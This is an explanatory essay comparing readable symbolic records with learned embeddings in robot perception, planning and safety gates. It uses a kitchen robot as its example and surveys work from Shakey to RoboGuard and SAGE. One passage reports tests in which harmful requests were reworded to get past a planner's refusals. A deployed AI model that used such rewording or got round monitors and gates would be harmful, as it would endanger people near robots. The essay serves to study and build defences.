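# Structured Intermediate Representations and Direct Learned Inputs in Embodied AI

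## What passes from a robot's sensors to its decisions

An embodied AI system, such as a robot or a self-driving car, senses and acts in the physical world. It must turn sensor measurements, such as the brightness of pixels, distances to surfaces and the pressure on a gripper, into motor commands. Engineers disagree about what form the information should take in between. In some designs, the software produces a readable description of the scene and the goal, containing words such as "kettle" and "child", and later parts of the system work from that description. In others, a neural network turns the sensor data into a large array of numbers, which goes directly to the part that chooses the action or the part that checks it.

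*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain in a self-driving car as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. A household robot has much the same parts under slightly different names. Sensors take measurements, and perception software interprets them. The goal is the outcome the robot should bring about. The policy chooses actions, so it covers both planning and control. A gate permits, blocks or sends back a proposed goal or action before the robot carries it out, though many robots have none. The actuators are the motors and grippers that move.

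A modular system divides the processing between sensors and actions into separate parts with defined inputs and outputs. An end-to-end system is a single learned mapping from sensor data to actions, and it may contain no identifiable goal or gate.

### One moment in a kitchen

A hypothetical robot has one arm and a camera. An adult on the far side of the kitchen tells it to bring the kettle. The kettle is on the table, and a small child stands near the table.

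One way to represent this moment is an embedding (or perceptual tensor), the array of numbers into which a neural network turns camera or other sensor data. Suppose that the network produces 256 tokens, where a token is a row of 1,024 numbers and each number takes up sixteen bits. Roughly speaking, each row starts from one square of a 16-by-16 grid laid over the camera picture, though later layers of the network mix information between the squares. The whole array holds 262,144 numbers, or 524,288 bytes. It might begin like this:

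```
0.0173  -1.284  0.442  0.0091  -0.318  ...
```

When a neural network turns a camera image into an array of numbers, nobody assigns a meaning to each number. A child in view may shift thousands of entries a little, but changes to the lamp, the tablecloth or the camera angle shift the same entries. Another network trained on such arrays can often use them very well, but a person can't interpret them by reading them.

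The alternative is a structured intermediate representation: a readable record between perception and action, consisting of named objects, properties, relations or goals. For the same moment it might be this:

```
objects:     robot, kettle, table, child, adult
predicates:  on(kettle, table)
             near(child, table)
             hand_empty(robot)
goal:        at(kettle, adult)
```

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects. The last line is a symbolic goal, a statement of the outcome the system is working toward, written in a fixed vocabulary whose meanings someone has to define. If near(child, table) is defined as "within one metre", then a child 1.1 metres away does not count as near the table, even if a parent would say the child is near it.

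The record also depends on grounding, the step of determining from sensor data which objects are in the scene and which predicates hold. If the perception software misclassifies the child as a chair, the record will be wrong but just as well formed.

The record takes up fewer than 200 characters, so the embedding is more than 2,500 times as large. That ratio is a poor guide to how much useful information each one holds, because many of an embedding's numbers encode overlapping information and some of the others may encode irrelevant details, such as the floor tiles. Still, the record omits whether the kettle has just boiled and whether its cord hangs over the edge within the child's reach. A designer who thought of these could add hot(kettle) and reachable(child, cord). The embedding might already encode some sign of the steam, but it might not if nothing in the network's training rewarded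 it for telling a steaming kettle from a cold one.

### The policy's input and the gate's input

The kitchen robot's policy and its gate can each receive either symbols or embeddings, which gives four possible arrangements. People who argue about symbols and embeddings often fail to separate what the policy receives from what the gate receives.

| | Gate receives the record | Gate receives the embedding |
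|---|---|---|
| **Policy receives the record** | A planner works from on(kettle, table), and a rule checks the goal against near(child, table) | A planner works from the record, and a learned classifier judges the scene from the camera embedding |
| **Policy receives the embedding** | A learned policy steers the arm from the camera embedding, and a rule checks a readable goal before the arm moves | A learned policy and a learned classifier both work from the numbers |

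The arrangement at the lower left matters most for the dispute because it gives embeddings to the policy and symbols to the gate. The policy can adjust its grip to the exact tilt of the handle, which the five-line text record has no word for, while the gate can still apply a written rule about hot vessels and children. The case for giving the policy rich perceptual input is therefore compatible with the case for keeping a readable record and written rules at the gate.

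Even with this arrangement, the gate might approve at(kettle, adult) while the policy, working from the embedding, reaches for a mug. The record would then lack faithfulness, which requires that a recorded goal or reason actually influenced the action it is said to explain. The policy and the gate can also share errors. If the software derives the record from the same embedding that the policy uses, and that embedding contains little information about the child, both will fail to detect the child. A separate camera or a separately trained detector for the gate would reduce that risk but would add expense.

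### From Shakey to vision-language-action models

The readable record is the older of the two ideas. From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey. Nilsson (1984) collected the project's technical reports in *Shakey the Robot*. Shakey carried a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch sensors that the team called cat whiskers. Its model of the world consisted of statements in first-order predicate calculus, a formal logic of objects, properties and relations. For one set of planned experiments, the model started with 170 statements. They gave the positions of boxes, which rooms each doorway joined and whether anything blocked the way. Some recorded the probable error in a position, so the team did not treat the record as certain.

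An operator typed tasks in English. One planned task was to use a certain box to block a certain door from a certain room. A language program converted that sentence into BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), a symbolic goal in the modern sense, where the three names stand for the door, the room and the box.

The STRIPS program found a way to reach such goals. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described it in *STRIPS* while its implementation was still incomplete. This kind of planner uses operators, each of which models an action the robot can take. An operator has a name, preconditions that must hold before it applies, and effects, which the program stores as a list of statements to delete from the world model and a list to add. In the kitchen, an operator grasp(kettle) might require hand_empty(robot). Applying it would delete hand_empty(robot) and on(kettle, table) and add holding(robot, kettle). The program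 searches for a chain of operators that leads from the current model to one in which the goal is provably true.

To keep the search manageable, Nilsson and Fikes had each operator list only the relations it changes, and the program assumes that all the others stay the same. This works well for boxes, which stay put unless the robot moves them. But a child can walk away from the kitchen table on her own, and the outdated relation near(child, table) then stays in the model until perception replaces it.

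The Shakey team planned for a mild version of this problem. In the blocked-door experiment, they would put an extra box in the robot's path, in a room whose contents the model listed as unknown. A vision routine would measure the box, name it BOX3 and record in the model that it blocked the doorway. The program would then look for another route. The routine also recorded BOX3 as pushable without visual evidence, an assumption the team called perhaps optimistic in their description in Nilsson's collection. They removed other grounding problems by preparing the building, which is partly why the robot's vocabulary matched its surroundings. They painted the boxes red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without detectable markings and used regular overhead lighting to get rid of most shadows.

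Shakey also had reflexes. It would not move while a cat-whisker sensor was touching something, unless a program overrode the reflex. This simple gate took its input from a switch rather than from the logical model, while the planner worked entirely from symbols. Giving the policy and the gate different inputs is therefore about as old as robot planning.

Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology memo published as a journal paper in 1986, objected to the usual division of robot control into a chain of sensing, world representation, planning, task execution and motor control. Builders needed a working version of every piece before the robot could run. Brooks proposed dividing the problem by behaviour instead. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders, and the next explores. Each layer links sensors to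 actuators, so sensor readings need not all pass through one central representation. Higher layers can suppress the outputs of lower ones, which otherwise keep working, so a robot with a slow or broken upper layer still avoids walls. Brooks also thought it a mistake to build a special world in which simple models could be exact. The painted boxes of the Shakey project are a fair example of such a world.

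The 1985 memo, which demonstrated the system in a detailed simulation, was more moderate than its reputation. Its eight levels included building maps, and the upper ones included reasoning about identifiable objects and making plans. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, went further, arguing that the parts of an intelligent system should interface directly to the world through perception and action, with little traffic between them. He reported robots that ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Neither work should be read as early support for embeddings. Brooks built the memo's layers by hand from small finite-state machines (devices that step between a limited number of states), and he objected to routing everything through a central description of the world. The same objection might well apply to an embedding that feeds every part of a robot.

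Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, described the learned alternative, a neural network that steered a van using images from a camera and a laser range-finder. It had 1,217 inputs: a video image of 30 by 32 points, a range image of 8 by 32, and one value for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one steering direction. After training on 1,200 simulated road pictures, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Training took half an hour, whereas the university's other groups had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach a similar level of performance.

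Pomerleau did not specify what the network's 29 intermediate units should represent. He wrote that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features", and he examined the connection weights to find out what the units had learned. A typical unit responded to whole roads in one to three positions when the training roads all had the same width, but only to the road's left edge when the widths varied. The training images therefore changed what the units represented. Pomerleau could work this out by eye for 29 units, but doing so for 262,144 numbers would be much harder.

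When Pomerleau replaced the range image with a constant picture free of obstacles, the van drove no worse, so the steering depended little on the range sensor even though it was connected to the network. He also warned in his paper that a network trained on examples with too little variety would perform poorly when it took over from the human driver. This problem is now called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used.

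Both lines of work continued into the 2020s at much larger scale. A language-model planner uses a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to turn a request such as "bring the kettle" into a list of steps or a formal goal. The Shakey team gave this job to a small language program and STRIPS. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps images and an instruction to robot actions. It is closer to ALVINN, but takes a spoken or written request as an extra input. The modular chain also remains in use. Ullrich and colleagues describe current driving software as predominantly modular, with learned components inside the modules. Some recent driving systems pass embeddings between their parts but also keep readable outputs.

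### Auditability and expressiveness

The main advantage of the readable record is auditability, which is how far an outsider can establish from records what the system took to be true, what it intended and why it acted. Suppose the kitchen robot spills hot water close to the child. If the log contains near(child, table), perception found the child and the investigator should look at the rules or the policy. If that line is missing, the fault probably lies in perception. If the log contains only the embedding, the investigator needs another model to interpret it and some reason to trust that model. Kapse (2026) makes a similar claim about cars in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, that a modular design makes it easier to trace an error to one part. Fixed interfaces also help before an accident, because they allow engineers to assure each part separately, provided that it performs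 to its specification. It is less clear how much of these benefits remains when the record had little influence on the action.

Embeddings are attractive for their expressiveness, which is how many decision-relevant differences between situations a representation can carry. Kapse notes that an object detector typically outputs a bounding box and a class label and drops the surrounding context. Ullrich and colleagues describe two roads where that context affects how fast a car should drive. On a city street, school has just let out, a school bus is waiting on the left, and children may step out between the parked cars on the right. On a motorway, the right lane is congested and the lane ahead is clear. A perception module that reports only free space gives comparable results for both, yet the legal maximum speed could be too fast on the city street and reasonable on the motorway. An engineer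 could add predicates for schools, buses and the time of day, but another street might need different ones. An embedding of the camera images may already distinguish the two roads, but engineers would have to test whether it does, because they can't tell by inspecting its values.

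## How images and instructions become a symbolic goal

Software has to produce every line of the kitchen robot's record from a camera picture and a spoken request. The conversion takes five steps: detect the objects, estimate their properties and relations, apply confidence thresholds, translate the instruction into a goal, and bind each name in the goal to an object in the scene. Some designs merge several of these steps into one query to a large model, which still has to perform them. In current systems, neural networks do most of the conversion.

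### From the picture to a list of facts

An object detector, usually a neural network, labels things in an image and gives each one a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. For the kitchen it might return table 0.99, kettle 0.97 and child 0.62. *GSR* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system whose detector isn't limited to a fixed list of object types. Another network estimates each object's position and orientation. For objects with working parts, the system also tracks keypoints, such as the handle of a mug or the zipper of a pencil case.

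The software then works out how the objects relate to each other, sometimes using simple geometry. De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, turn labelled image regions into statements of the form subject, relation, object, and count two things as near when they are less than 0.5 metres apart. To decide whether a robot is inside a restricted zone, they divide the area where the two image regions overlap by the total area the regions cover together, and report a violation when the result exceeds a threshold. A robot standing entirely inside a zone fifty times its size scores only 0.02. Whether the log contains the word "inside" therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which a reader of the log is unlikely to realise. Some relations are harder to reduce to a formula, such as "tilted against" and "partially occluded",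 which appear in the scene graphs (lists of objects and the relations between them) in *RoBoSR* (2026).

Thresholds turn the scores into statements. With a threshold of 0.5, a child who scores 0.62 is recorded with the same certainty as a table that scores 0.99. A child who scores 0.48 is left out, and the record doesn't show that one might be there. Designers can keep the score beside each statement, much as the Shakey team stored the probable error of some positions. They can also set a lower threshold for children than for kettles. The robot will then sometimes stop for a doll, but that delay is less serious than missing a child, who could be scalded.

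### From the request to a goal

Planning programs commonly read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that splits a problem into two files, as *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) explains. The domain file contains what stays fixed: the predicates, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The main parts of the kitchen's problem file might be:

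```
(:objects robot1 - robot   kettle1 - kettle   table1 - table
          child1 adult1 - person)
(:init    (on kettle1 table1)
          (near child1 table1)
          (hand-empty robot1))
(:goal    (and (at kettle1 adult1)
               (hand-empty robot1)))
```

The goal now includes (hand-empty robot1), which it lacked in the previous section. Without this condition, the robot could satisfy the goal by standing next to the adult and holding the kettle indefinitely. The adult never mentioned letting go, so the translator had to add it. A classical planner also treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. If perception was unsure about (near child1 table1) and left it out, the planner proceeds as though the child were not near the table.

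Binding connects the words of the request to these names. "The kettle" is easy to bind when there is one kettle and harder when there are two. If the adult said "bring me the kettle", the word "me" needs a binding too. If the software attributes the voice to the child instead, the goal becomes (at kettle1 child1). This is valid PDDL that a planner can solve, so the robot carries a kettle to a small child unless a gate rejects the goal.

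### The symbol grounding problem

An engineer could replace child1 with x17 throughout the file and the planner would find the same plan. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols that a program manipulates only by their shape could mean anything beyond what people read into them. He compared the program to someone learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

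Harnad's proposed solution builds symbols up from the senses. Iconic representations are internal copies of sensory input that let a system tell two inputs apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things the system could confuse with them, such as horses from mules. A basic symbol is the name of such a category. Because names can combine, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra on first sight from the description "horse" and "stripes". Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the features, so the basic symbols in his scheme would depend on a learned component.

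Harnad wrote in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the grounding problem concerns models of the mind and not AI in general, though he thought grounding might improve performance in robotics and machine vision. His behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the objects and states its symbols refer to. For the kitchen robot, near(child, table) should appear whenever a child is near the table, regardless of the child's clothes or the lighting, and only then. Engineers can measure that without deciding whether the robot understands the word "child". *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls Harnad's problem ill-posed because it assumes a mistaken view of the mind as a symbol system, but this objection leaves the test largely intact. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's problem concerns symbolic AI only. A policy that works straight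 from embeddings therefore falls outside it, although engineers still have to find out whether the policy responds to the child.

### Language models as translators

Shakey's small language program worked in a building that the team had prepared for it. Large language models can handle much looser requests, but they have no information about the room unless someone provides it. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with SayCan, a system that picks steps from a fixed list of skills and never writes a formal goal. The language model scores each skill by how likely it is to be a useful next step. A learned value function uses the robot's current observations to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and carries out the skill with the highest product.

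Suppose the language model gives "pick up the kettle" 0.6 and "find a kettle" 0.3. If no kettle is in view, the value function might give these skills 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a kettle first. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills involving 17 objects and tested SayCan on 101 tasks with a real robot. Grounding through the value functions nearly doubled performance over ungrounded versions. The list of steps was readable, but a network's unexplained estimates linked it to the scene. In Code as Policies, also from 2022, a language model instead wrote programs to control the robot.

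Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, went back to formal goals. A human expert supplies the domain file, GPT-4 writes the problem file from an English description, and a classical planner searches for the plan. They tested seven domains with 20 tasks each. In a domain about rearranging piles of blocks, this system solved 90% of the tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone solved 30%. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) describes several similar systems that also outperformed a language model planning alone.

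The gain in *LLM+P* depended on giving GPT-4 a worked example from the same domain. Without one, success fell to zero in all seven domains. *LLM+P* includes a failed problem file that looks correct but contains an invented predicate, (empty), and omits that one block is on the table. The planner guarantees a logically correct plan only for the problem as the file states it.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested goal translation on its own. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals across eight domains, including 45 that could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, and only one reply in the test had invalid syntax. But each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 impossible ones, even though the prompt invited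 it to refuse and listed possible reasons.

This kind of error is worrying for a robot. If the adult says "bring me the kettle once it has cooled" and the vocabulary has no predicate for temperature, the translator should report that it cannot express the condition. If it instead writes (at kettle1 adult1), it drops the condition, and the result looks exactly like a correct translation of a simpler request. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but the test used planning problems and video games, where the software already has the exact state of the world.

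### Learning predicates from images

In *LLM+P* and the test by Balyo and colleagues, the predicates were available from the start. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) leaves most of the choice of predicates to a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text as input. Its method, pix2pred, starts with a few demonstrations and enough predicates to state the goals. For clearing and wiping a table, these were WipedOffTable, InsideContainer, Holding and HandEmpty. The VLM uses images from the demonstrations to propose more predicates, over 100 in most test domains. A search then adds them one at a time, keeping those that most improve a score for how well a planner would do on the demonstrated tasks. For the table task, it kept only a few, including OnFloor and IsEraser. The method failed entirely when it used every proposal without this selection.

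The VLM also determines which predicates hold while the robot is working. The software sends it the camera images and a statement such as NoObjectsOnTopTable(short_round_coffee_table), and it returns true, false or unknown. The method counts "unknown" as "false", so uncertainty is lost, as it is when a detector drops results below its threshold. Nobody defines "on top" in centimetres, so in practice the VLM's outputs determine what the predicate means. Someone who reads the English name in a log may assume a definition that doesn't exist.

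Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, using 6 demonstrations for the table and 10 for operating a juicer. It produced correct plans in 15 of 15 table trials and 10 of 15 juicer trials. All of the real-world failures came from the VLM misjudging a predicate. A VLM that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, succeeded in 11 table trials and 5 juicer trials. Each variation had only three trials. The researchers also wrote an unambiguous description of every relevant object by hand, so the results provide little evidence about binding.

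The selection procedure keeps predicates that help with the demonstrated tasks, so it may drop ones that matter for safety. If no child appeared in the demonstrations, or the child's position never affected the plan, the procedure would have no basis for keeping near(child, table). A designer who wants that predicate for a gate would probably have to add it by hand.

In GSR (Grounded Scene-graph Reasoning), Hu and colleagues use a scene graph as the robot's main description of the world. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 1.6 million examples to read the graph and an instruction and output the next action. On the long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the model succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 68% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Gemini did better in four of the ten task groups. The competing models also received scene graphs, so the comparison supports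 training a model to reason over graphs but isn't evidence that graphs work better than embeddings.

After the first stage of training, the GSR model sometimes named objects that weren't in the graph, such as "apple" instead of "apple_01". Hu and colleagues added a reward for naming an object that is in the graph. This discourages invented names, but the model gets the same reward for naming apple_01 or apple_02, whichever one the user wanted.

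A readable goal therefore still depends on learned perception. The structure only moves the opaque step to the point where a network decides that near(child, table) is true. This is still useful because an engineer can compare that judgement with the actual kitchen.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the robot's decision depends on five predicates, each is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so roughly one record in ten contains at least one false statement. With ten predicates, the chance of a fully correct record falls to 82%, and with twenty, to 67%.

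Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one dark or blurred picture can cause errors in several predicates at once. The chance that all five are right is 90% if no two errors ever coincide, 98% if they always do, and otherwise somewhere in between. When errors coincide, fewer records are bad, but the false lines in a bad record may agree with each other, which makes them harder to notice.

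The instruction adds more chances for error. If translation were right 94% of the time, roughly the middle of the range Balyo and colleagues found, and binding were right 98% of the time, everything would be right about 83% of the time. This is only an illustration, since their test involved other tasks and the binding figure is invented.

A robot can sometimes complete a task even when some statements about the scene are false. Hu and colleagues tested this by randomly dropping or flipping relations in GSR's scene graphs. In a graph with twenty relations, 5% noise would corrupt one on average. On the hardest tasks about spatial order, their measure of task progress fell from 0.94 to 0.86 with 5% noise and to 0.75 with 10%. On the hardest tasks with abstract goals, it fell from 0.25 to 0.12 with 10% noise. Random noise may understate the difficulty, because perception tends to fail in patterns,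 such as repeatedly missing a child half hidden by the table. Hu and colleagues left detailed measurements of how accurately their system builds the graphs to future work, so it is unclear which noise level resembles real use.

An overall accuracy of 98% can also be misleading when a dangerous situation is rare. If a child is near the table in one picture out of a hundred, a detector that always answers "false" is right 99% of the time. Engineers therefore need to know how often a detector misses a child who is there. Misleading objects or text in a scene can also cause errors in this step.

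Finally, a statement that was true when the software wrote it can be false by the time the robot acts. In the test by Balyo and colleagues, the models' average response times ranged from 1.6 to 15.8 seconds, long enough for a child to cross a kitchen. GSR's detector runs 15 times a second, and a child walking at one metre per second moves only about 7 centimetres between updates. A robot can therefore translate the request slowly, as long as it checks the child's position again before it moves. In some of their real-world runs, Athalye and colleagues had the robot plan again between actions, which catches changes during the previous action. But if carrying the kettle is a single ten-second action, near(child, table) could be ten seconds out of date by the end.

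## How a rule-based gate checks a symbolic goal

Once the kitchen robot has a readable goal, a gate can compare it with written rules before the robot moves. A very simple gate would reject (at kettle1 adult1) whenever the kettle is hot and near(child, table) is true. This check takes little computation, but it ignores the robot's route. A hot kettle may be harmless next to an adult but dangerous on the way there if the route passes the child. Checking the planned steps as well as the goal catches more of these dangers.

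### Checking a plan one step at a time

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a household planner in which a language model writes the plan and about 250 lines of Python check it. The checking program uses no language model. It keeps a symbolic state with five fields: arrived (where the robot is), found (what it has located), holding, opened (which containers it has opened) and on (what it has switched on). Each action has preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. The most common preconditions are:

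```
Pick x     the robot has found something and is holding nothing
Place r    the robot is holding something and has arrived at r
Open x     the robot has found x   (same for Close, TurnOn, TurnOff)
PutIn c    the robot has opened c
```

The program checks the actions in order. If an action's preconditions hold, the program applies its effects to the state and goes on to the next action. If they don't, the program stops and records the step number, the action and a reason from a fixed list, such as "no find before pick" or "place, wrong location".

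Suppose the language model splits the kettle request into two sub-goals, fetching the kettle and delivering it to a counter beside the adult. It outputs MoveTo(table) and Pick(kettle) for the first, and MoveTo(counter) and Place(counter) for the second. The plan leaves out locating the kettle, which the robot must do before grasping it.

| Action | What must hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MoveTo(table) | no listed condition | arrived = table |
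| Pick(kettle) | found something, holding nothing | blocked: "no find before pick" |
| Find(kettle), new | no listed condition | found = kettle |
| Pick(kettle), new | found something, holding nothing | holding = kettle |
| MoveTo(counter) | no listed condition | arrived = counter |
| Place(counter) | holding something, arrived = counter | holding = nothing |

After the block, the software sends the reason to the language model, which rewrites only the remaining steps of the fetching sub-goal and leaves the delivery sub-goal unchanged. To test this approach, Bui and colleagues caused one failure in the middle of each task. Every method they compared recovered every time, but SAGE needed 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model than planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan.

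The published rule for Pick requires only that the robot has found something, so a robot that had found a mug would pass the check for picking up the kettle. The repair procedure checks the rewritten steps once, and if they fail, it gets another version from the model and returns it unchecked. A strict gate therefore has to check every action again just before the robot carries it out. Bui and colleagues also tested SAGE's checker in this role.

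None of the five fields represents a person or a temperature, which is a more serious gap for the kitchen. A plan that carries boiling water past the child would pass every check in the table. The paper calls the actions that the gate blocks "unsafe", but a robot that tries to pick up something it hasn't located will usually just fail. A precondition describes whether an action can work, not whether it is safe. The same program could enforce a safety rule if a designer added fields for hot objects and nearby children, and a precondition on Pick that uses them.

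### How well the checks worked

Bui and colleagues used 75 household tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, and five open-weight language models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The simulator accepted 71% of the steps in SAGE's plans, compared with 60% for a planner that wrote the whole plan at once. This comparison used only 38 of the tasks, and the overlap between those tasks and the example plans in SAGE's memory favoured SAGE.

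A better test of the gate is to add it to several planners. The share of accepted steps rose by about 11 percentage points for the one-go planner, which has no memory of examples, so the overlap can't explain the gain. For three planners with more structure, including SAGE itself, the gains were between 2 and 8 points and not statistically significant. The gate seems to help most when the planner makes many elementary mistakes. It takes a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a computer small enough for a robot to carry.

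On the standard benchmark, SAGE only tied with the best competing planner at covering the objects each task involved. All the strong planners got full marks on 52% of the task instances, which left little room for a difference. SAGE led on harder tasks that combined two or three goals. It was harder to measure whether the robot finished the job because the automatic checkers were unreliable, so two people, one of them an author of the paper, judged 72 results without knowing which planner had produced each one. They rated 53% of SAGE's attempts as successful, and 40% of the one-go planner's.

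The main remaining failure was object naming. On the combined tasks, about half of the steps in SAGE's plans named an object that was not visible, nearly the same share as in the competing planner's plans. Some of these may have been real objects inside a cupboard, but the gate's rules don't determine which object a name refers to. On a separate benchmark with its own scoring, adding the gate removed redundant steps but did not change the share of goals correctly achieved.

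*SAGE* is a preprint. Its planner ran on robot-grade hardware, but all the actions took place in simulation. A test on a physical arm is future work.

### Rules about what must never happen

Preconditions apply to the moment before an action, but the child may move while the robot is carrying the kettle. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about a whole sequence of moments. It adds operators such as G ("at every moment"), F ("at some moment") and U ("until") to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The rule "never carry a hot object while a child is within one metre" becomes:

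```
G ¬( carrying_hot ∧ child_within_1m )
```

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A monitor for this rule is a machine with two states, "kept" and "broken". At each update it receives the two truth values. If both are true, it moves to "broken" and stays there, because no later event can undo the violation.

| Time | Carrying a hot object | Distance to child | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | no | 0.6 m | kept |
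| 2 s | yes | 1.8 m | kept |
| 3 s | yes | 1.2 m | kept |
| 4 s | yes | 0.9 m | broken |

The warning at the fourth second comes too late, so the gate needs a prediction to act earlier. If the child walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second and the robot moves towards her at 0.5, the gap closes at 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, during which the gap can shrink by up to 0.6 metres. It should therefore begin stopping when the gap is 1.6 metres, which leaves at least 1 metre between them.

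Even that may not be enough, because the child can walk up to a stationary robot holding the kettle. The formula depends partly on her position, which the robot doesn't control. A designer could instead write a rule the robot can always keep, such as never moving a hot object towards a child within two metres.

The rule F at(kettle, adult) requires the robot to deliver the kettle at some point. A monitor can't report the rule as broken while the robot is still running, because the delivery could still happen, so designers usually need to add a deadline.

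*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, a gate that uses LTL. The designer writes a few general rules in English, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. A language model then reads the robot's current map of places and objects and turns the rules into LTL formulas for that building. This model never receives the user's request. Ordinary software converts the formulas into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time. If the machine ends in an acceptable state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise the software discards the plan and replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the safety formulas.

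Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, using 70 requests for harmful behaviour in three kinds of simulated environment. When they worded the requests to get past the planner's own refusals, the share of unsafe plans that went ahead fell from 92.3% to 2.3% with RoboGuard, though it reached 5.2% in the hardest condition. All ten harmless tasks still succeeded. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all of the harmful plans in a set of 35 requests.

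The paper includes a proof that the output always satisfies the safety formulas, whatever the robot's planner proposes. The remaining failures came from the formulas. In some tests, for example, the gate had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In the office simulations, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%, even with the same software enforcing the formulas. RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one test the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about them until the robot found someone.

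The basic statements in RoboGuard's formulas are actions with a target, such as going to a certain region. The one-metre rule would therefore probably become a ban on entering the region around the child, which is much coarser. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable where safety depends on the details of motion. For example, a robot that carries a kettle too fast can spill it in any region.

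### What a fixed list of actions guarantees

SAGE and RoboGuard both use a limited list of named actions. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state what such a list can guarantee for software agents in scientific work, and the argument carries over to robots. Their gate has a finite set of action types A, type constraints on each action's parameters, a set of policy rules, and a function σ that maps an action, its parameters and the current context to "allow" or "deny". The language model can only propose actions. A separate program computes σ, and a trusted component carries out the actions that σ allows.

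If σ is implemented correctly, involves no language model, and every action has to pass through it, then no model output can make the system carry out an action that is outside A or that σ denies. If the kitchen robot's list has no Throw, for example, no wording of the request and no planner error can produce Throw(kettle). Training alone can't guarantee this, because it only makes the action less likely. But the guarantee depends on the rules, the recorded state and the enforcement all being correct.

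Bhattarai and Vu distinguish safety as a whole from authorisation, which means that the system does only what its rules permit. A person can still use an authorised email program to send a harmful message. In the kitchen, the rules might permit each of Pick(knife), MoveTo(child) and Place(floor), but together these actions would leave a knife on the floor next to a child. A rule about sharp objects would prevent this, but somebody has to think of it. Bhattarai and Vu concede that designing gates is hard and that no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They reply that the gate only has to enforce policies that people have specified, even if these sometimes block legitimate actions.

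Another objection is that a finite list is too restrictive. Bhattarai and Vu answer that the operator can add any legitimate action to it. For a household robot this could mean a lot of work, since each new action, such as wiping up a spill, also needs preconditions, effects and safety rules. Some of this work can be automated. Bui and colleagues' program inferred preconditions from records of which actions had succeeded, and recovered 14 of 16 rules. The method is less suited to safety rules, because a log of successful actions doesn't show which of them endangered someone.

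A gate can apply a correct rule to a false record of the state, and perception is only one source of false records. After a failure, SAGE reconstructs the state by replaying the program's completed actions. If the child has moved the kettle since the robot found it, the field "found" still contains the kettle. A gate that updates its state from sensors after each action would record more of these changes, but its state would also include the sensors' errors.

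In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a gate and a monitor for a simulated arm on a mobile base and ran 1,000 trials. The gate stopped 480 of 499 unauthorised actions. The 19 it missed depended on context, such as the use of an otherwise permitted skill in a setting where the rules forbade it. During execution, the monitor detected 61.3% of the violations the researchers introduced, such as excessive force or speed. Without the monitor, the system detected none, because the earlier checks had already approved the actions.

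The monitor did worst when a person came too close to the robot, detecting only 24.2% of these cases. It checked for this only if the robot was set to share its space with people. The exact percentages are weak evidence about real sensors, because the simulation used a preset probability to decide whether the monitor detected a violation. But a household robot could easily have the wrong setting too, for instance if it was configured for an empty workshop and then moved to a kitchen.

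A gate can also crash. Qin and colleagues made theirs fail closed, so a crash stops all actions. This is sensible if the robot is about to pick up a kettle. If it is already holding one above the child, stopping could be more dangerous than finishing the movement.

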